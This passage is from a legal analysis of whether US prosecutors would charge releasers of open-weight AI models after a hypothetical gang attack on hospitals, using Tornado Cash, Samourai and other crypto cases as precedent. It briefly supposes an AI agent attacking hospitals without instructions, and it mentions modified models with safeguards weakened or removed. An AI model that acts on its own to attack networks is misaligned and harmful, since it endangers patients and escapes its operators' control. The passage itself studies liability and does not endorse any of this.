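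The Alien Chat developers resemble both the modifier, because they weakened a model's restrictions, and the laboratory that sells access, because they ran a paid service. Running the service made them easier to convict, because their own app produced the text and they took money for it. If they had only published a modified model for others to run, prosecutors would have had to attribute the users' output to them, much as the Dutch court attributed the laundering through Tornado Cash to Pertsev. American prosecutors could seldom bring a case like the one against the Alien Chat developers, because the First Amendment protects most sexual writing for adults.

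## Would prosecutors charge a releaser of open weights, and which one?

Prosecutors decline many cases they could legally bring, and occasionally bring one that the law barely supports. Whether they charged someone who released a model would depend on the strength of the evidence, how much harm the model caused, and whether they could charge anyone else.

Suppose a gang downloads an open-weight model, builds an agent on it and locks the computers of 30 American hospitals for two days. Several patients die. The police identify the gang, but its members live in a country that won't extradite them.

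### Reasons to charge

Just Security's guide predicts that when people suffer real harm, society will look for someone to blame and may stretch traditional criminal law to do so. After the hospital attack, the releaser might be the only suspect American police could arrest.

Prosecutors can also gain from a doubtful legal theory without winning a trial. If the defendant pleads guilty, as Samourai's founders did, no appeal court examines the theory and the law stays unsettled. A company might instead sign a deferred prosecution agreement, which also leaves the law unsettled. The company typically pays a penalty and accepts conditions, and in return prosecutors eventually drop the charge.

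Local federal prosecutors sometimes go further than the Justice Department's public statements suggest. The Manhattan office asked to retry Roman Storm despite the department's new policy on developers. Crypto Valley Journal reports that 66 organisations have asked the Trump administration to drop the case. The attorney general could order the office to drop it, so the department's leadership has at least tolerated the prosecution.

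The department's policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, who would be the ones to consider a homicide charge over the dead patients. Voters elect most state attorneys general and nearly all local prosecutors. An elected prosecutor may benefit from charging an unpopular company even if he later loses the case, and a county prosecutor in Indiana charged Ford over the Pinto.

### Reasons to decline

In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti of the Justice Department said that developers of neutral tools who lack criminal intent should generally not answer "for someone else's misuse of those tools". Federal prosecutors would have to reconcile a charge with that statement. He was speaking about cryptocurrency, but he also called the law technology neutral, so Just Security's guide infers that the department is unlikely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent.

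The Trump administration has also encouraged American companies to publish open weights, and indicting one of them for doing so would be awkward. This protection would do little for a Chinese company, and because it is political, a disaster at 30 hospitals could weaken it quickly.

The evidence may also be weak. Investigators might never learn which model the gang used, and if they did, prosecutors would still have to prove the releaser's state of mind. An acquittal would give other releasers a ruling or verdict to cite, so a cautious prosecutor might leave the matter to a civil suit.

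### Two fraud cases that failed on one element

In two recent cryptocurrency cases, prosecutors stretched the old wire fraud statute to charge defendants who had taken large sums from strangers. Judges in Manhattan acquitted the defendants of wire fraud in both cases because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that would matter to the person deceived.

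In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a decentralised trading platform. He used his inflated holdings as collateral to withdraw more than $100 million in other people's cryptocurrency. A jury convicted him, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the wire-fraud verdict in May 2025. The software had let Eisenberg borrow against his collateral without requiring him to promise anything. Subramanian also set aside two convictions for manipulating the market because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong district.

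The second case involved Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 2023 they took about $25 million in 12 seconds from traders who used bots on Ethereum. The bots looked for large purchases that were about to go through, bought the same token first, and sold it right after at the higher price. The brothers submitted purchases as bait. They also ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to the ledger. When its turn came, they exploited a software flaw to see the bots' private orders and replaced some of the transactions with their own.

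The jury deadlocked in November 2025. One juror said they agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law, according to NDTV's *US Judge Declares Mistrial In MIT Grad Brothers' $25 Million Crypto Fraud*. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that the bait transactions contained no promise about how the block would be arranged. Prosecutors also argued that the brothers had lied by signing an invalid block header, the summary that identifies a block. Clarke answered that prosecutors had not shown the signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since a validator could accept a financial penalty instead.

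#### Would the acquittals help a releaser?

The two cases would help a laboratory most directly against a wire-fraud charge. A laboratory that posts weights and says nothing about their safety has made no false statement. But if a laboratory tells paying customers that its model cannot break into networks, after its own tests showed that it can, prosecutors would have the misrepresentation that was missing in both cases. They would still have to show that the laboratory lied to obtain money or property, which would be harder if it gave the model away.

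The acquittals also support the broader argument that a judge should require proof of every element of an offence, even when the conduct looks wrong. In a computer-intrusion case, the missing element would probably be intent. Steptoe's lawyers expect autonomous agents to raise the same tension between old statutes and new technology.

These rulings offer a releaser limited reassurance because neither binds other judges. According to Protos, Clarke expressly did not decide whether the brothers had committed "uncharged crimes". Prosecutors could choose a better-fitting statute next time, and Storm's judge has so far read Section 1960 broadly. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* lists Storm's trial among three failures by federal prosecutors in 2025, although the jury convicted him on one count.

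The Peraire-Bueno acquittal is final because the jury had deadlocked, but it came two and a half years after the indictment. Raymond notes in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist* that the case went to trial despite the new administration's friendlier approach to cryptocurrency.

### Which releaser would prosecutors choose?

The table ranks the four example releasers from most to least likely to face a charge after the hospital attack. The ranking assumes that each lives in the United States and that investigators have traced the attack to that person's model or software. The order is a judgement, because no American prosecutor has yet charged anyone for releasing weights.

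| Releaser | Likeliest charge | Strength of the case | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Modifier who advertises to criminals | Aiding and abetting computer intrusion and extortion | Strong if he promoted the model for such attacks | He took money from the gang or answered its questions | He only called the model "uncensored" and never dealt with criminals |
| 2. Maintainer of agent software | The same, or a Section 1960 charge if her software moves customers' money | Weak before a specific warning, moderate after it | She fixed a problem for the gang after learning its plans | She blocked the gang when the police named it |
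| 3. Laboratory that also sells access | Aiding and abetting, or reckless homicide in a state court | Usually weak, but stronger if staff knowingly kept serving the gang | A manager overruled staff who wanted to close the account | The gang used only a downloaded copy |
| 4. Laboratory that uploads weights and does nothing further | Reckless homicide in a state court | Very weak | It hid tests in which the model attacked hospital networks | It tested the model, reduced the danger and recorded its reasons for publishing |

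The modifier could face charges even if nobody had died, because prosecutors have pursued sellers of hacking tools for years and would need no new legal theory. He is also the most likely of the four to plead guilty, since he may have little money for lawyers and prosecutors could use his own messages to convict him. The police may not know who he is, and that is his best protection.

It's less obvious that the maintainer should rank above the laboratory that sells access. She probably reads her own messages and writes her own updates, so prosecutors can prove what she knew. At a large laboratory, one employee may have seen the warning while another renewed the account. The laboratory would also have records of what the gang asked the model to do, which could make it more useful to prosecutors as a witness than as a defendant. If its managers had kept the gang as a customer for the revenue,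 the laboratory would rank above her, and public anger would make a charge even more likely.

Federal prosecutors would have almost nothing to charge the last laboratory with. The main risk is an elected state prosecutor charging the laboratory after finding a memo in which a tester warned managers about hospitals. But because the gang freely chose to attack, the prosecutor would find it hard to prove that publication caused the deaths, and a judge might well dismiss the case before trial.

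If an agent had attacked the hospitals without instructions and no gang were involved, the modifier would stand out less as the likely defendant, because he would have had no hacker to aid. The person who ran the agent would become the more obvious suspect.

### Releasers outside the United States

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so the most likely releaser may be out of US prosecutors' reach. Prosecutors have a similar problem with Storm's co-founder Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen who is still at large. Federal courts cannot begin a criminal trial unless the defendant is present, so the charges against him have produced no verdict.

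The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. An indicted engineer could keep working in China but would risk arrest when traveling abroad. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 because American prosecutors had accused her of bank fraud. She could not return to China for almost three years.

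Even then, extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Fraud is a crime in Canada, which made the request for Meng possible. A Canadian court would be much less likely to grant a request for an engineer who had only published a file, though it might if prosecutors had evidence that he helped the gang get into the hospitals.

The Treasury can impose sanctions without an arrest or a trial. It sanctioned Semenov on the day prosecutors unsealed his indictment. If it sanctioned a Chinese laboratory, Americans could no longer do business with the laboratory, and American hosting sites would probably remove its models.

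It is less clear whether an American could keep using a copy she had already downloaded. She could cite the Fifth Circuit's ruling that nobody owns Tornado Cash's immutable contracts. The government would reply that the laboratory still owns the copyright in its weights and licenses them to users, though it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. She might also rely on the exemption for informational materials, though Judge Failla refused to apply it to Storm's code.

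Weaker trade restrictions would not stop downloads. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, on a list that restricts what Americans may export to it. Zhipu kept publishing models, and Americans could still download them.

### What happened to the privacy tools?

The best-studied example is Tornado Cash, which the Treasury sanctioned in August 2022. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transactions fell by about 72%. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found falls of more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains. The pool contracts still worked, but people who risked penalties had stopped using them or helping others to use them. Seven of the ten largest relayers never came back, according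 to *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery.

Many of the people who stopped using Tornado Cash after the sanctions were probably law-abiding. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) found that about 14% of depositors before the sanctions had received their money from centralised exchanges, compared with under 3% afterwards. These exchanges have compliance programmes, so a thief has reason to avoid them. The paper also cites a study that found attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025.

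The studies disagree about how well the mixer recovered. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real rebound by June 2025, three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Bitquery reports that deposits rose by about two-thirds in April 2025 but remained far below their 2022 level. In its longer dataset, the number of deposits reached a record in July 2026.

That record overstates the recovery. About two-thirds of the month's deposits were of the smallest size, and since the delisting Tornado Cash has had about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions. On 23 July, the busiest day of 2026 up to then, one hacker supplied $44 million of the $57 million deposited, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

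Sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash, but convicting a model's publisher would not make it illegal to use the model. A prosecution would therefore probably reduce use of an open model less than the sanctions reduced use of Tornado Cash.

#### After the Samourai arrests

The arrests of Samourai's founders in April 2024 are a better guide, because the government charged the developers without sanctioning the tool. Whirlpool stopped when the authorities seized its servers. The developers of Sparrow, another Bitcoin wallet, then removed their Whirlpool software, according to a post on the Bitcoin Development Mailing List.

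Companies that had not been charged also reacted. Within days, zkSNACKs, which ran Wasabi Wallet's mixing service, blocked American users, and it closed the service that June. The French company ACINQ withdrew its Phoenix wallet from American app stores, although Phoenix was for everyday Bitcoin payments, not mixing. It brought Phoenix back in April 2025, after Todd Blanche's memo.

Other developers carried on. Former Wasabi developers launched a wallet that sends the coins users want to mix to a surveillance company for screening, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Ginger Wallet*. In September 2024, unnamed developers used Samourai's public code to launch a wallet called Ashigaru, Bitcoin News reports. Their first mobile version left out the Whirlpool mixer. They later restored it in a form that works only over Tor, a network that hides where computers are, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Ashigaru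 Whirlpool and Terminal v1.0.0 Released*. The police would have a harder time finding Ashigaru's servers and founders than they had finding Samourai's.

#### Copies already downloaded

Prosecuting a model's publisher would affect existing copies even less than prosecution affected the mixers. A mixer hides people less well when it has fewer users, but the hospital gang's copy of a model would work just as well after the publisher was convicted.

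A prosecution could still affect what people publish next, as the reactions of zkSNACKs and ACINQ suggest. It might also affect hosting sites and cloud companies. Brownworth and colleagues studied block builders, the businesses that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks. Some large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions only after a court in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023, a ruling that the Fifth Circuit later reversed. Hosting sites might likewise wait for a court to rule on a new legal theory before removing any models.

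### Would the threat improve release decisions?

A laboratory has to consider the danger before it publishes, but at present much of the harm from a bad decision falls on strangers, such as hospital patients. A large laboratory could treat the civil penalties under California's SB 53 as a business expense, whereas a manager sentenced to prison would have to serve the time himself. A manager who knew that prosecutors might one day read his records would have a good reason to listen to a tester who wanted another month of testing.

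The mixers offer some support for this argument. In May 2023 a mixer called Railgun adopted a system that checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses. Its share of transactions among Ethereum's privacy tools grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025, according to Wu and Bear. Tornado Cash's decline explains part of that growth, but Wu and Bear also think users wanted to be able to show their money was clean. Legal pressure may therefore have moved people towards a safer product. But a laboratory would have to take most of its precautions before releasing the weights, whereas Railgun can check each deposit as it arrives.

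The argument against relying on prosecution is that it mainly threatens people who publish under their own names in countries that cooperate with American police. An American laboratory might stop publishing weights while its Chinese competitors continued, and the hospital gang would download a Chinese model instead. The threat could also stop harmless releases, as the Samourai arrests led Phoenix to leave American app stores.

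Some American releasers would post their models anonymously instead, which is easier than running a mixer anonymously because the uploader can disappear afterwards. Anyone who found a dangerous flaw would then have nobody to report it to, whereas a laboratory that publishes under its own name can receive reports, warn users and release a better version. Anonymity is less practical for a company that spends $100 million training a model, so most anonymous releases would probably be modified versions of existing models, including ones with the safeguards removed.

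The case against prosecution is stronger if prosecutors charge people merely for publishing weights, because a careful laboratory could avoid that risk only by keeping its weights private. If they charged only people who recruited criminals or hid alarming test results, a laboratory could avoid charges by behaving honestly and would have much less reason to move abroad. The person who modifies the weights already has strong reasons to hide, and those would remain.
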